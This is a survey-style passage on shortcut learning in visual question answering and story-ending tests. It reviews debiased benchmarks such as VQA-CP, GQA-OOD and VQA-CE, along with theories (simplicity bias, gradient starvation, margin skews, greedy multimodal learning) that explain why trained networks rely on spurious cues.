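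Wrong or ambiguous labels could also lower the scores. *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* (2022) had people check the answers of models trained and tested on VQA v2. Among answers with an automatic score of 90% or more, at least four raters rejected 48 from one type of model and 76 from another. To make a cleaned-up subset, *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) relabelled every question by hand and dropped any pair with an ambiguous photograph. It kept only yes/no questions, because open ones can have several correct answers. But label noise explains a fall in scores only if the new examples have more of it than the old ones. That is plausible in VQA v2, where people wrote the new examples' questions about a different photograph.

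The repair also introduced a new pattern, because workers picked the photographs closest to the original more often than chance would predict. In *On the Flip Side*, Grand, Szanto and colleagues (2018) tried to guess which of the 24 similar photographs the workers had picked. Ranking the photographs only by similarity to the original put the workers' choice in the top five 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a random ranking. Workers may have stopped at the first suitable photograph, or the question may make sense more often for the closest ones. An ordinary question-answering model sees one photograph at a time and can't use this pattern. But Goyal and colleagues had proposed using the workers' choices to train models that explain an answer by finding such a counterexample. Such a model could learn to pick similar photographs without using the question.

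### Different answers in training and testing

VQA v2 weakens the language prior, but its training and test sets still share whatever prior remains. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) therefore rearranges the existing data so that the prior learned from the training set is misleading on the test set. The result is called VQA-CP, for "changing priors", and has one version for each edition of VQA.

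They merged the training and validation questions and grouped those with the same opening words and the same answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" go in the same group if both answers are "white", but in different groups if one answer is "black". A program then assigned each whole group to either the training set or the test set. It chose training groups that covered as many of the words in the test groups as possible, so that nearly all the test vocabulary would appear in training.

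Suppose 100 questions begin with "What sport is", and the answers are "tennis" for 50 of them, "skiing" for 30 and "baseball" for 20. If the questions are split randomly into training and test sets, always answering "tennis" scores about 50% on the test set. If the tennis and baseball groups instead go into the training set and the skiing group into the test set, the same strategy scores zero. A model that recognises skiing can still succeed, because the training set includes "skiing" as the answer to other questions, such as "What is the man doing?" In the VQA-CP v1 dataset, "tennis" is the most common training answer for this type of question and "skiing" is the most common test answer.

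Agrawal and colleagues trained and tested each model on VQA v2 and then again on VQA-CP v2. These are the overall scores, followed by the yes/no scores on VQA-CP v2, in per cent:

| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 | Fall | VQA-CP v2, yes/no only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the question type | 32.06 | 8.76 | 23.30 | 19.36 |
| Question only | 43.01 | 15.95 | 27.06 | 35.09 |
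| LSTM and whole photograph | 51.61 | 19.73 | 31.88 | 34.25 |
| NMN | 51.62 | 27.47 | 24.15 | 38.94 |
| SAN | 52.02 | 24.96 | 27.06 | 38.35 |
| MCB | 59.71 | 36.33 | 23.38 | 41.01 |

(The first method would score zero on VQA-CP if the people who supplied the answers always agreed.) NMN assembles a network from modules according to the structure of the question, and SAN uses attention. SAN scores slightly higher than NMN on VQA v2 but lower on VQA-CP, so the choice of test can change which model looks better.

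The yes/no scores are the strongest evidence here that the models were following the training answers. Guessing at random would score at least 50%, and every model scored well below that. Poor vision could lower a model's score to the level of guessing, but not below it. On questions beginning "is there a" in VQA-CP v1, where the common answer changes from "no" to "yes", all the models' scores fell by about 70%.

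Most of the models still gained accuracy from the photograph. SAN's lead over the question-only model is 9.01 points on both the original dataset and VQA-CP, and the leads of NMN and MCB are larger on VQA-CP. Only the simplest model's lead shrank, from 8.6 to 3.8 points.

*The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of such tests, overstates the case when it claims that falls in accuracy on VQA-CP "directly reveal the extent of shortcut learning". It reasons that only the statistics linking questions to answers change, but the models were trained on the rearranged training set, where the priors are sharper than in VQA v2. If all the "is there a" questions with the answer "yes" are in the test set, a model never sees that answer to such questions in training, and it makes no mistakes on them there by always answering "no". The same model might rely on the prior much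 less after training on VQA v2, where both answers occur.

Hudson and Manning raise a related objection, that VQA-CP penalises models, "maybe unjustly", for learning real properties of their training data. Teney and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that the near-reversal of answer frequencies also lets a training method score well just by avoiding the common training answers.

### Rare answers

A less artificial approach is to keep the ordinary training set and evaluate test questions with unusual answers separately. Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues did this with Hudson and Manning's GQA dataset in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* (2020). A program writes GQA's questions from lists of the objects in each photograph, their attributes and their relations, so each question comes with a record of what it is about.

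GQA-OOD groups questions by type and topic, such as the colour of roses. It keeps only groups with clearly uneven answers, meaning that the entropy of the answers, divided by the highest value possible for that number of answers, is below 0.9. An answer counts as rare if it occurs at most 1.2 times as often as the average answer in its group. For example, suppose 100 questions about roses have 70 answers of "red", 20 of "pink", 7 of "white" and 3 of "blue". The average is 25 and the limit is 30, so "red" is frequent and the other three are rare.

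A question-only model scored 34.8% on questions with frequent answers and 24.0% on those with rare ones. UpDown, a standard model from 2018 that applies attention to detected objects, scored 49.1% and 42.1%. LXMERT, which was pretrained on millions of other image-text pairs before training on GQA, scored 57.7% and 49.8%. Gaps of 7 or 8 points hardly justify the claim by Kervadec and colleagues that such models "(dramatically) fail" on rare combinations. The description fits better when they count only the rarest answers, where accuracy drops to about 30 points below the overall figure.

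UpDown was trained on two versions of GQA to check that the test responds to shortcuts. One version had smoothed answers and the other kept the original, more uneven answers. The model trained on smoothed answers scored 60.7% overall and 24.6% on the rarest answers, while the model trained on the original answers scored 59.8% and 18.3%. Overall accuracy therefore showed little of the effect of the uneven training data.

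The errors also tend toward frequent answers, as expected if the model relies on a prior. LXMERT gave a frequent answer to 25% of the questions whose correct answer was rare, and to 42% of those with the rarest correct answers.

Poor vision can make a model rely on frequent answers. Kervadec and colleagues trained a model that received the true list of objects in each scene instead of the photograph, and its accuracy hardly depended on how rare the answer was. They take this as evidence that a model with perfect visual input can learn to reason without depending much on biases in the data. The result also suggests that the other models relied on common answers partly because their visual input was not good enough. If a model cannot distinguish a pink rose from a red one, its best guess is "red", the more common answer. Better vision would change that guess even if the model still combined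 evidence in the same way.

### Cues in the question and the picture together

VQA-CP and GQA-OOD deal with answers that a model could predict from the question. In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) searched for cues that can also involve the image. They reduced each VQA v2 training example to a list of the words in the question, the objects a detector found in the image, and the answer. They then used a program to find combinations that occurred in about eight or more examples and predicted one answer at least 30% of the time.

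It found about 1.12 million such rules, around 90% of which combine words in the question with objects in the photograph. One rule answers "tennis" whenever the question contains "what" and "sport" and the photograph contains a racket. This rule is right in 98% of the 667 training examples it applies to. It fails when the question is "What sport field is in the background?" and the photograph shows a racket in front of a soccer field.

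As this rule shows, a shortcut can be hard to distinguish from the intended rule. In most cases, someone who answers "tennis" after seeing a racket has looked at the relevant evidence. The answer is wrong only when the question is about something else in the picture.

Dancette and colleagues then divided the VQA v2 validation set. In 147,681 examples, at least one rule gives the right answer. In 63,298 examples, which they call VQA-CounterExamples or VQA-CE, every rule that applies gives a wrong one. Because the models keep their ordinary training on VQA v2, this test avoids the sharpened priors of VQA-CP. The scores are in per cent:

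| Model | All examples | At least one rule works | Every rule fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules themselves | 42.3 | 61.1 | 0.0 |
| Question only | 44.1 | 58.6 | 11.6 |
| SAN | 55.6 | 68.5 | 26.6 |
| UpDown | 63.5 | 76.7 | 33.9 |
| BLOCK | 63.9 | 77.7 | 32.9 |
| ViLBERT | 67.8 | 80.5 | 39.2 |

The full models score about 29 points lower on the counterexamples than overall, and Dancette and colleagues conclude that all of these models exploit shortcuts. BLOCK scores higher than UpDown overall but lower on the counterexamples, so a small improvement in overall accuracy can come entirely from the easier examples.

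The size of the drop is hard to interpret, though, because the selected examples can be difficult for reasons other than shortcuts. "Yes" and "no" are less common answers among the counterexamples, which makes lucky guesses rarer. A mislabelled example is also likely to contradict every rule and end up in this set. Even a model without shortcuts would therefore score lower on it.

Comparing individual rules with the models' answers gives more direct evidence. One rule answers "skateboarding" if the question contains "what", "this" and "sport" and the photograph contains a skateboard. It applies to 31 validation examples and is wrong on four of them. UpDown and ViLBERT gave the rule's answer every time, including on those four. The question-only model mostly answered "baseball" and never gave the rule's answer, so the full models must have used the picture. Dancette and colleagues searched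 a very large number of rules for those that agreed best with the models, and most of these apply to few examples. The perfect agreement is therefore partly a result of the search and does not show how common such behaviour is.

### Nine tests for one model

Si, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, tried to separate the cues. For their dataset, VQA-VS, they pooled VQA v2's training and validation examples and randomly drew training, validation and test sets from them. From this test set they made nine out-of-distribution tests. Each groups the examples by a different cue, such as the question's opening words, its most informative other word, an object in the photograph, or a combination of these. As in GQA-OOD, each test consists of the examples with rare answers in groups where the answers are unevenly distributed.

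UpDown scored 65.2% on the ordinary test and averaged 46.8% on the nine others. Its scores on those nine ranged from 32.4%, where the cue was the opening words, to 56.9%, where the cue combined the opening words, another word and an object. LXMERT scored 72.2% on the ordinary test and averaged 53.7% on the others. Si and colleagues stress that LXMERT does better on all nine, which they attribute to the better representations it gained from pre-training on a large collection of images and text. LXMERT shows no progress on their other measure, the gap between ordinary and out-of-distribution scores, which is 18.4 points for UpDown and 18.5 for LXMERT.

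They conclude that the models learned all nine shortcuts, but the tests overlap too much to show this. Of the examples in the opening-words test, 79% are also in the test for a single object, so a model that used only the opening words would do badly on many examples in both tests. Even a model that used no shortcuts might do worse on rare answers, because the training set has fewer examples of them.

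Another of their experiments changed only the training set. As they replaced examples that had rare answers with ones that had typical answers, keeping the total number constant, UpDown's accuracy on rare answers dropped substantially. The difficulty of the test pictures cannot explain the drop, because the pictures stayed the same. The drop could still come from a stronger shortcut, from having fewer examples with rare answers to learn from, or from both.

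UpDown's results also show how much the drop in score depends on test design. On unusual examples, UpDown scores 7 points below its score on frequent answers in GQA-OOD, about 18 points below its ordinary score in VQA-VS, and almost 30 points below its overall score in VQA-CE. The datasets and comparisons differ, so these figures are not three estimates of how much UpDown relies on shortcuts, and it is safer to compare models on the same test.

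### New endings for old stories

The story-ending data was biased because people write differently when asked for a wrong ending. Sharma, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test*, collected 5,000 new five-sentence stories and tried two ways of getting wrong endings.

The first method kept the original procedure, in which one worker writes both endings, but told the worker to keep both endings on the story's subject, within two words of each other in length and, if possible, similar in tone. In the second method, a worker saw the complete story and edited its last sentence until the story no longer made sense. The edited sentence had to make sense by itself and stay within three words of the original length, and the worker could not simply insert "not".

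Sharma and colleagues compared the two methods using an endings-only classifier that relies on length, sentiment, sentence complexity and short sequences of words and characters. The classifier had scored 71.5% on the original test. Its score fell only to 70.9% on endings from writers who had been asked to be careful, and to 69.5% on edited endings. Sharma and colleagues preferred the editing method, and then kept only stories for which three checkers agreed about both endings. The result, version 1.5 of the Story Cloze Test, has 1,571 validation cases and 1,571 test cases.

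Some further results, and a different score for the endings-only classifier, come from the slides of their conference talk, *Tackling the Biases in the Story Cloze Test Endings* (2018). The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Model | Original test | Version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues' classifier, endings only | 71.5 | 64.4 (paper) or 55.8 (talk) |
| Schwartz and colleagues' classifier, endings only | 72.4 | 55.6 |
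| cogcomp, story and endings | 77.6 | 60.8 |
| First GPT model, story and endings | 86.5 | 81.1 |
| People | 100 | 100 |

Chance is 50%, so the repair removed about a third of the classifier's advantage over guessing according to the paper's figure, and almost three quarters according to the talk's. Neither the paper nor the slides explain the difference. The classifier may have been trained on the new validation set in one case and on the old one in the other. A classifier trained on the old endings would miss any new habits of the people who did the editing. The paper says that 64.4% is still high for a model that never sees the story, and that hidden patterns must remain.

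The cogcomp model, which judges whether an ending fits the story's sequence of events, emotional course and topic, had the best score on the original test when Sharma and colleagues wrote their paper. Its score fell by 16.8 points on the new test, and they conclude that it had learned biases in the endings instead of understanding the stories. Unlike the falls on VQA v2, this one is much larger than the endings-only classifier's, which the paper reports as 7.1 points. The new test probably also removed some of cogcomp's legitimate evidence. A wrong ending made by editing the right one tends to keep its topic and tone, so checking whether these fit the story no longer helps much.

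The first GPT model, which had learned from a large amount of text before training on the task, lost only about 5 points. According to the slides, this suggests that it understands stories more deeply and does not merely exploit the details of one test. It scored 81.1%, at least 16 points more than either classifier achieved from the endings alone, so it probably used the story. But it could also have found patterns in the endings that the simpler classifiers missed. Training the same model on the new endings without their stories would show how much of its score the endings alone can explain.

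## Why supervised learners take shortcuts: theory and controlled experiments

Models trained on data that contains a shortcut often rely on it even when they could have learned the intended rule. This is partly because learning the intended rule sometimes lowers the loss very little, and partly because of how training lowers the loss. Researchers have studied the second cause mainly on small artificial datasets, where they know what the shortcut is because they built it in.

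### How much the loss rewards looking

A model's average cross-entropy loss is lowest when its probabilities match the true frequencies of the answers. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, use this fact to calculate the cost of ignoring the image. The best possible model that uses both the question Q and the image V gives each answer A its probability P(A|Q,V). Its average loss is H(A|Q,V), the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows both. The best model that ignores the image can only output the language prior, P(A|Q), and its average loss is H(A|Q). The difference is

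best loss without the image − best loss with it = H(A|Q) − H(A|Q,V) = I(A;V|Q)

The quantity on the right is conditional mutual information, the amount that the image adds to what the question already reveals about the answer.

Suppose that 87% of the answers to a certain kind of question are "yes", which is roughly the figure for VQA questions beginning "Do you see a". Then

H(A|Q) = −0.87 × log₂(0.87) − 0.13 × log₂(0.13) ≈ 0.56 bits

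Uncertainty cannot be negative, so the image can lower the loss by at most 0.56 bits per question, compared with 1 bit if "yes" and "no" were equally common. For questions beginning "Is there a clock", where 98% of the answers are "yes", the limit is 0.14 bits. The actual reduction is smaller if people disagree about the answer, because some uncertainty then remains even with the image.

Goyal and colleagues' results from retraining on VQA v2 fit this calculation. Their pairs of similar photographs raised H(A|Q), and their strongest model then gained more from the photographs, even without a larger training set.

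Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the training loss cannot identify grounding. This is true only when the difference in loss between a model that uses the image and one that ignores it is zero or too small to matter. Their data cover ten domains, from chest X-rays to video frames, and the image raised accuracy by 1 point in one domain and 77 in another. They rightly warn that such accuracy figures do not measure I(A;V|Q), the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known, but an image that adds almost no information could not raise accuracy by 77 points.

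A learner that reached the lowest possible average loss would use the picture even for a reward of 0.14 bits, so a small reward cannot alone explain why a model ignores the picture. The training procedure must also favour the shortcut. Ahmed and colleagues likewise attribute the final choice between the two models to the optimiser.

### One simple feature among many complex ones

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, trained networks on data in which any single feature was enough to solve the task. Each example was a list of 50 numbers. The first was positive for one class and negative for the other, so one threshold separated the classes. Each of the other 49 fell into one of five bands that alternated between the classes, so a rule based on any one of them needed four thresholds. Shah and colleagues define a feature's simplicity by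 the number of straight pieces that the boundary between the classes needs.

Shuffling a feature's values among the test examples breaks its link with the correct class, which makes it possible to test whether a trained network used that feature. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 complex features together had no effect on their predictions. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the simple one was absent from the training data.

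The same thing happened when Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten 0 above each photograph of a car and a handwritten 1 above each photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one reached 95.4% accuracy when it classified the vehicles without the digits.

In these experiments the simple feature was as reliable as the complex ones, so using it did not lower the networks' accuracy on ordinary test data. Shah and colleagues then added noise to the simple feature so that it could give the right answer only 95% of the time, while each of the complex features, now with seven bands, was always right. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on the test. They scored 98% to 99.9% on the training examples, so they had evidently memorised many of the exceptions instead of learning a complex feature that would have classified them correctly.

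Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer. The training data have one simple feature, one feature with three bands, and noise. After a few training steps, the weights on the simple feature are roughly √d times as large as those on the three-band feature, where d is the number of inputs. The proof uses the hinge loss, which becomes exactly zero once an example is classified correctly by a sufficient margin, so it does not directly cover cross-entropy.

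### Fading gradients

With cross-entropy, the order in which a network learns its features can affect what it learns at all. For two possible answers, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, let f be the model's output and m = y × f its margin, which is positive when the model is right. The loss on one example and the size of its gradient are

loss = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

gradient = 1/(1 + eᵐ)

The gradient determines how much the example changes the model. It is 0.5 when the model favors neither label (m = 0) and about 0.007 when m = 5. Once one feature has raised the margin to 5, the example contributes about 75 times less to learning any other feature.

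*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for this effect and described how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) developed the theory and illustrated it with points that form two interlocking crescents on a plane. A network with 500 hidden units learns a curved boundary between them. Moving the crescents apart just enough for a straight line to fit between them makes the network use only the horizontal position. Neither longer training nor common ways of preventing overfitting restored the curved boundary.

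The paper's main theorem concerns two features that occur together in the training examples. Let s₁ and s₂ be their strengths, and let z₂ be the trained network's response to the second feature. If s₁² > s₂², then

dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0

Strengthening the dominant feature therefore weakens the network's final response to the other feature. The proof assumes that the two features overlap only slightly and that the network is very wide, with an output approximately linear in its weights.

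In real datasets a shortcut usually has exceptions, which keep the gradient from vanishing. Suppose a share p of the answers to a set of yes/no questions are "yes", and a model has learned exactly this prior. If we then add a picture feature that is +1 when the right answer is "yes" and −1 when it is "no", the gradient on its weight is the average probability that the model gives to the wrong answer, which is p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p). Before the model learned the prior, the gradient was 0.50 whatever the value of p.

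| Share of "yes" answers | Most that the image can lower the loss | Gradient on the picture feature once the model knows the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bits | 0.50 |
| 87% | 0.56 bits | 0.23 |
| 98% | 0.14 bits | 0.04 |

By this estimate, a model that has already learned the prior starts learning to use the picture about 13 times more slowly on the clock questions. The gradient disappears, and this learning stops, only if the model also fits the exceptions, for instance by memorising them.

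The coloured-digit experiment in *Gradient Starvation* is a weaker test of the paper's theory than some of its other experiments. A network sorts coloured digits into low and high. The colour matches the label 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test, where standard training scores 23.7%. The experimenters deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, so the digit's shape predicts the label only 75% of the time. Colour is therefore the better evidence in training, and even a perfect learner would follow it whenever the two disagree. Such a learner would score about 10% on the test, so gradient starvation isn't needed to explain the network's low score.

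A better test uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The task is to tell blond hair from dark hair, and the hair is visible, so a model does not need gender as a clue. Blond men make up only 0.85% of the training photographs. A model trained in the standard way scored 94.6% overall but 40.4% on blond men. Under the theory, a penalty on large outputs should help because it keeps gradients from fading. Adding this penalty raised the score on blond men to 83.2% and lowered the overall score to 91.6%. The result matches the theory's prediction, although the penalty may work for another reason.

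### Reliable features and easy features

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) object that the "strength" of a feature in this theory combines its predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the answer, with its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

They built data in which they could vary the two separately. Each example had a shortcut value and a core value, whose signs matched the label with chosen probabilities. They spread each value over 100 input numbers and multiplied it by a chosen factor, and a larger factor made it more available. Because both values were unreliable, a perfect learner would use both to some extent. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured reliance on the shortcut relative to the best possible classifier:

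shortcut bias = reliance of the trained model − reliance of the optimal classifier

Reliance here is how much more closely the decisions follow the shortcut than the core feature.

In one setting, the core feature predicted the class correctly 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's factor was 64 times larger. The networks relied on the shortcut more than the optimal classifier did. This bias increased with added layers and was larger in networks with nonlinear units than in linear ones. In a version with pictures, the colours of a circle and a square both indicated the class. An image network relied too much on the circle's colour, the less reliable clue, when the circle was four times as large as the square.

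Hermann and colleagues showed mathematically that in a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLUs (units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero), the feature with the larger product a × μ has more influence. Here a is the feature's scaling factor, and μ is the distance of each class's average value from zero, which grows with predictivity. For features that are right 90% and 85% of the time, μ is 1.28 and 1.04, so the less reliable feature should have more influence once its scaling factor is about 1.24 times larger.

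The theorem gives only the direction of the bias, and the difference first appears in a ninth derivative, so the effect could be tiny at such a ratio. The derivation also replaces the exact ReLU formula with an approximation.

To test availability on more natural images, Hermann and colleagues used photographs of waterbirds and landbirds in which the bird predicted the label 99% of the time. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much further than an optimal classifier's would. Accuracy rose again when they enlarged the birds or removed patches or colour from the background. These changes made the background harder to use without altering how often it matched the label, so the recovery is good evidence that availability matters separately from predictiveness.

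Which shortcuts are available also depends on the type of network. Geirhos and colleagues used a network that could sort their stars and moons by location. They remark that a convolutional network could not have done this, because it applies the same filters everywhere in a picture.

A shortcut's availability and its correlation with the correct label are harder to separate when nobody has built the features by hand. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the measured availability of a shortcut rose with that correlation. The same measure failed to detect one shortcut in the bird photographs because the network learned another one earlier. A model may therefore use a feature even when its measured availability is low.

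### Margins and memorised exceptions

None of these accounts explains why a model may use a shortcut even when the intended feature is perfectly reliable and just as simple. In that case, the model can drive its loss to zero by using the intended feature alone. Two groups explain this by looking at what happens after a model classifies all its training examples correctly.

Once a linear classifier labels every training example correctly, larger weights still lower the loss because they make every margin bigger. If training continues long enough, the classifier approaches the direction of the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest sum of squared weights among those that give every training example a margin of at least 1. Whether it uses the shortcut depends on which combination of features can reach those margins with the smallest weights.

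Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, first show a case where a classifier does not take the shortcut. If the intended feature is always exactly +1 or −1, the max-margin classifier ignores the shortcut, however often the two agree. Real pictures vary more, and the weights needed to classify handwritten digits correctly grow with the number of pictures, probably because a larger collection includes more difficult ones. A classifier can then need smaller weights if it uses the shortcut for most examples and the intended feature mainly for the few where the shortcut fails.

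Let r be the size of the weights needed to classify only the exceptions by the intended feature, divided by the size needed for the whole training set. For a shortcut that takes the values +1 and −1,

1 − 2√r ≤ weight on the shortcut ≤ 1/r − 1

If r is 0.04, the weight on the shortcut is at least 0.6. If r is close to 1, the upper limit on that weight is close to zero, so the classifier hardly uses the shortcut. Between those cases the formula can be uninformative, because the lower limit is zero or negative when r is 0.25 or more.

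Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew. They also describe a statistical skew, which arises because training time is finite. In the first steps, when all examples have about the same gradient, the shortcut's weight grows in proportion to 2p − 1, where p is how often the shortcut agrees with the label. Later steps correct this slowly, because the gradients have shrunk by then. The ratio of the shortcut's contribution to the intended feature's falls in proportion to 1/ln(t), where t is the training time, so halving its value at 1,000 steps would take a million steps in total.

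The two skews usually occur together, so Nagarajan and colleagues designed an experiment to isolate the statistical one. They made two copies of every picture, one in which the shortcut agreed with the label and one in which it disagreed. They then duplicated the agreeing copies until there were ten for every disagreeing copy. Duplicates do not change the max-margin classifier, because it depends on which examples exist, not how often each occurs. Networks trained on the unequal data were nevertheless more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut. This held for both digits and photographs, so the statistical skew affects nonlinear networks too.

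In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that a linear model can take the shortcut even when the intended feature is the correct label itself, +1 or −1. Each example had 300 numbers: the label, a shortcut that agreed with it 90% of the time and was ten times as large, and 298 numbers of random noise. They trained the model on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. The model got every training example right but fewer than 40% of the test examples, which is worse than guessing.

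Because the shortcut is ten times as large, a weight of 0.1 on it produces the same margin as a weight of 1 on the perfect feature. The shortcut gives the wrong answer for about 100 training examples, but the model can fit those by combining their random noise values, which differ from one example to the next. Puli and colleagues prove that this solution can have smaller total weights than any linear classifier that relies more on the perfect feature. The memorised noise doesn't help on new examples, so the model relies on the shortcut there.

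Their theorem requires exceptions to make up less than a tenth of the examples, and it needs enough noise features and a large enough shortcut. The model can have fewer weights than there are training examples, so the explanation does not depend on an oversized model.

A classifier with fewer weights than training examples would instead use only the perfect feature if it had to give every example the same margin. Puli and colleagues therefore tried loss functions that penalise very large margins. On CelebA, the new losses raised accuracy on the group the model classified least accurately from 72.8% to between 79.4% and 82.8%. One of these losses is the penalty proposed in *Gradient Starvation*, so its success supports both theories and does not distinguish between them.

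Neither theory of margins automatically extends to the networks that people use. According to the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), training also leads fully connected deep linear networks to the max-margin classifier. For other designs, including linear convolutional networks, it leads to a different classifier.

### When one input is faster to learn than another

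Visual question answering is more complicated because models usually process the words and the picture in different parts. Research on other tasks with several inputs shows that training such parts together can give poor results.

Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019), in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, trained networks to recognise actions in the Kinetics collection of videos. The inputs were the video frames, the sound and the optical flow, a record of how each point in the picture moves. These are the accuracies in per cent:

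| Inputs | Network trained on all of them | Best network trained on one of them |
|---|---|---|
| Frames and sound | 71.4 | 72.6 (frames) |
| Frames and optical flow | 71.3 | 72.6 (frames) |
| Sound and optical flow | 58.3 | 62.1 (optical flow) |
| All three | 70.0 | 72.6 (frames) |

A network with several inputs could match the best single-input network by ignoring everything else, but training did not find that solution. The combined networks almost always did better than the single-input ones on the training videos and worse on new ones, so they were overfitting. Wang and colleagues explain that the inputs overfit at different rates, which they measure between two points in training:

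overfitting-to-generalisation ratio = increase in the gap between validation and training loss / fall in validation loss

If the training loss falls by 0.5 and the loss on new videos falls by 0.2, the gap between them grows by 0.3, and the ratio of that growth to the fall in loss on new videos is 1.5. The audio part of the network overfitted most, so a training schedule that suited the frames was too long for the audio.

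This differs from shortcut learning in VQA, where the pattern also holds in the ordinary test data. The Kinetics task also differs from VQA in needing only one input. Wang and colleagues set aside tasks that need both inputs, because these have no single-input network to compare with.

Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, offer a hypothesis that applies more directly. They propose that a network comes to rely on the input it can learn from fastest and then does not continue to learn from the others. Their networks have one branch for each input, and the branches exchange information. To measure how much a branch benefits from the other input, they replace the information it receives with an average value:

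utilisation rate = (accuracy with the other input − accuracy without it) / accuracy with it

In a hand-gesture task with colour video and depth measurements, the colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy without information from the depth branch (a rate of 0.63 for depth), while the depth branch lost only 1% without information from the colour branch (a rate of 0.01 for colour).

When Wu and colleagues gave both branches identical inputs, the network favoured neither branch on average over many training runs. When the inputs differed, it tended to favour the same branch. This supports the idea that some property of the inputs determines which input the network uses. A measure of how fast each part of the network was learning followed the same pattern.

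Wu and colleagues' most dramatic result is on recognising digits. Each example paired a grey picture of a digit with a coloured one, and the colour strongly predicted the digit in training but not in the test. A network trained only on the grey pictures scored 99%, whereas one trained on both scored 45%. Part of this drop arises because the network averages the predictions of its two branches, so wrong predictions from the colour branch can outweigh correct ones from the grey branch. Wu and colleagues then changed the training to speed up learning from the neglected input whenever the two became unbalanced. The combined score rose to 91%, although the grey branch alone scored over 99%.

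On the gesture task and on a task with front and back views of 3D objects, the ordinary combined networks did slightly better than the best single-input ones, despite the imbalance. Speeding up learning from the neglected input added about 1 point or less. Unequal use of inputs therefore does not always reduce accuracy, but it does when the neglected input contains information the other lacks, or when the favoured input stops predicting the answer, as in the coloured digits.

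Ahmed and colleagues apply a similar argument to current models that answer questions about images. Developers usually build these models around a language model already trained on a huge amount of text. The language part therefore starts close to its best performance, which Ahmed and colleagues argue leaves little gradient for the visual part. The calculation above supports their argument for questions with very predictable answers, but less so for questions where the language prior is often wrong, because the errors keep the gradient large.

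### Where the explanations disagree

Hermann and colleagues proved that making a feature more available does not bias a wide linear network towards it, but Puli and colleagues showed a linear model relying on a shortcut despite a perfect alternative. The results differ because the data differ. Hermann and colleagues' inputs contained only the two features, so a linear model had no other inputs it could use to memorise exceptions to the shortcut. Their proof also covers the whole data distribution rather than a limited training set. Puli and colleagues supplied 298 random numbers and only 1,000 examples. Real training sets are more like the second case, since photographs and sentences are full of details unrelated to the answer.

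Puli and colleagues also argue that simplicity bias cannot explain their result, because a single threshold is enough for either of their features, which makes the two equally simple. They add that simplicity bias mainly describes early training and does not explain why a model fails to learn the better feature later. Shah and colleagues' experiments count somewhat against this second point, since their fully trained networks still ignored the complex features. Availability predicts Puli and colleagues' result, since the shortcut is ten times as large as the other feature. The margin theory explains that size matters because a larger feature needs a smaller weight.

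The theories differ on whether longer training helps. If a statistical skew causes the shortcut, the model's reliance on it fades with training, though extremely slowly, whereas if the max-margin classifier itself uses the shortcut, more training only brings the model closer to that classifier. The theories also differ on whether repeating the rare examples helps, because repetition removes a statistical skew but doesn't change the max-margin classifier. Discarding some of the common examples can change that classifier, but leaves a smaller training set.

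VQA v2 can't be used to decide between the theories because its new photographs changed three things at the same time. They made the question wording less predictive of the answer, raised the reward for using the image, and added new exceptions to the usual answers. An experiment could separate these effects by comparing a model trained on the new pairs with one trained on repeated copies of the old exceptions.

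Studies also disagree about weight decay, which keeps weights small during training. It did not help with the two crescents in *Gradient Starvation*, and Wu and colleagues found that a related penalty made their networks rely more on one input. In Puli and colleagues' tests on CelebA, however, changing the learning rate and weight decay shifted accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy by more than 20 points. They suggest that large values of both make training unstable and so prevent very large margins. A measurement of shortcut reliance therefore reflects the particular training run and its settings, as well as the dataset and the type of model.

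### Stories and endings

Most of this research uses pictures or artificial numbers, but the same argument about the loss applies to stories, with the two endings in place of the question and the story in place of the image. An endings-only classifier that is right 72.4% of the time, like that of Schwartz and colleagues, leaves at most 0.85 bits of uncertainty about which ending is right. Reading the story removes all of that uncertainty for people. Unless much better endings-only classifiers are possible, a model can therefore reduce its loss substantially by using the story, and by more than it can by looking for a clock.

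Availability is a more likely cause. A word such as "hates" appears in the ending itself, whereas judging whether Karen would hate her roommate requires combining several sentences. At least one of the story-ending models described earlier probably did this badly. Gradients also fade here, because the fading comes from the loss function and not from the kind of input.

The margin theory fits story endings less well. With only 3,740 endings to train on, a classifier with many features can easily memorise exceptions. But the style of an ending points to the wrong answer far more often than the one case in ten that Puli and colleagues' theorem allows. The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so its conclusion could still hold here.

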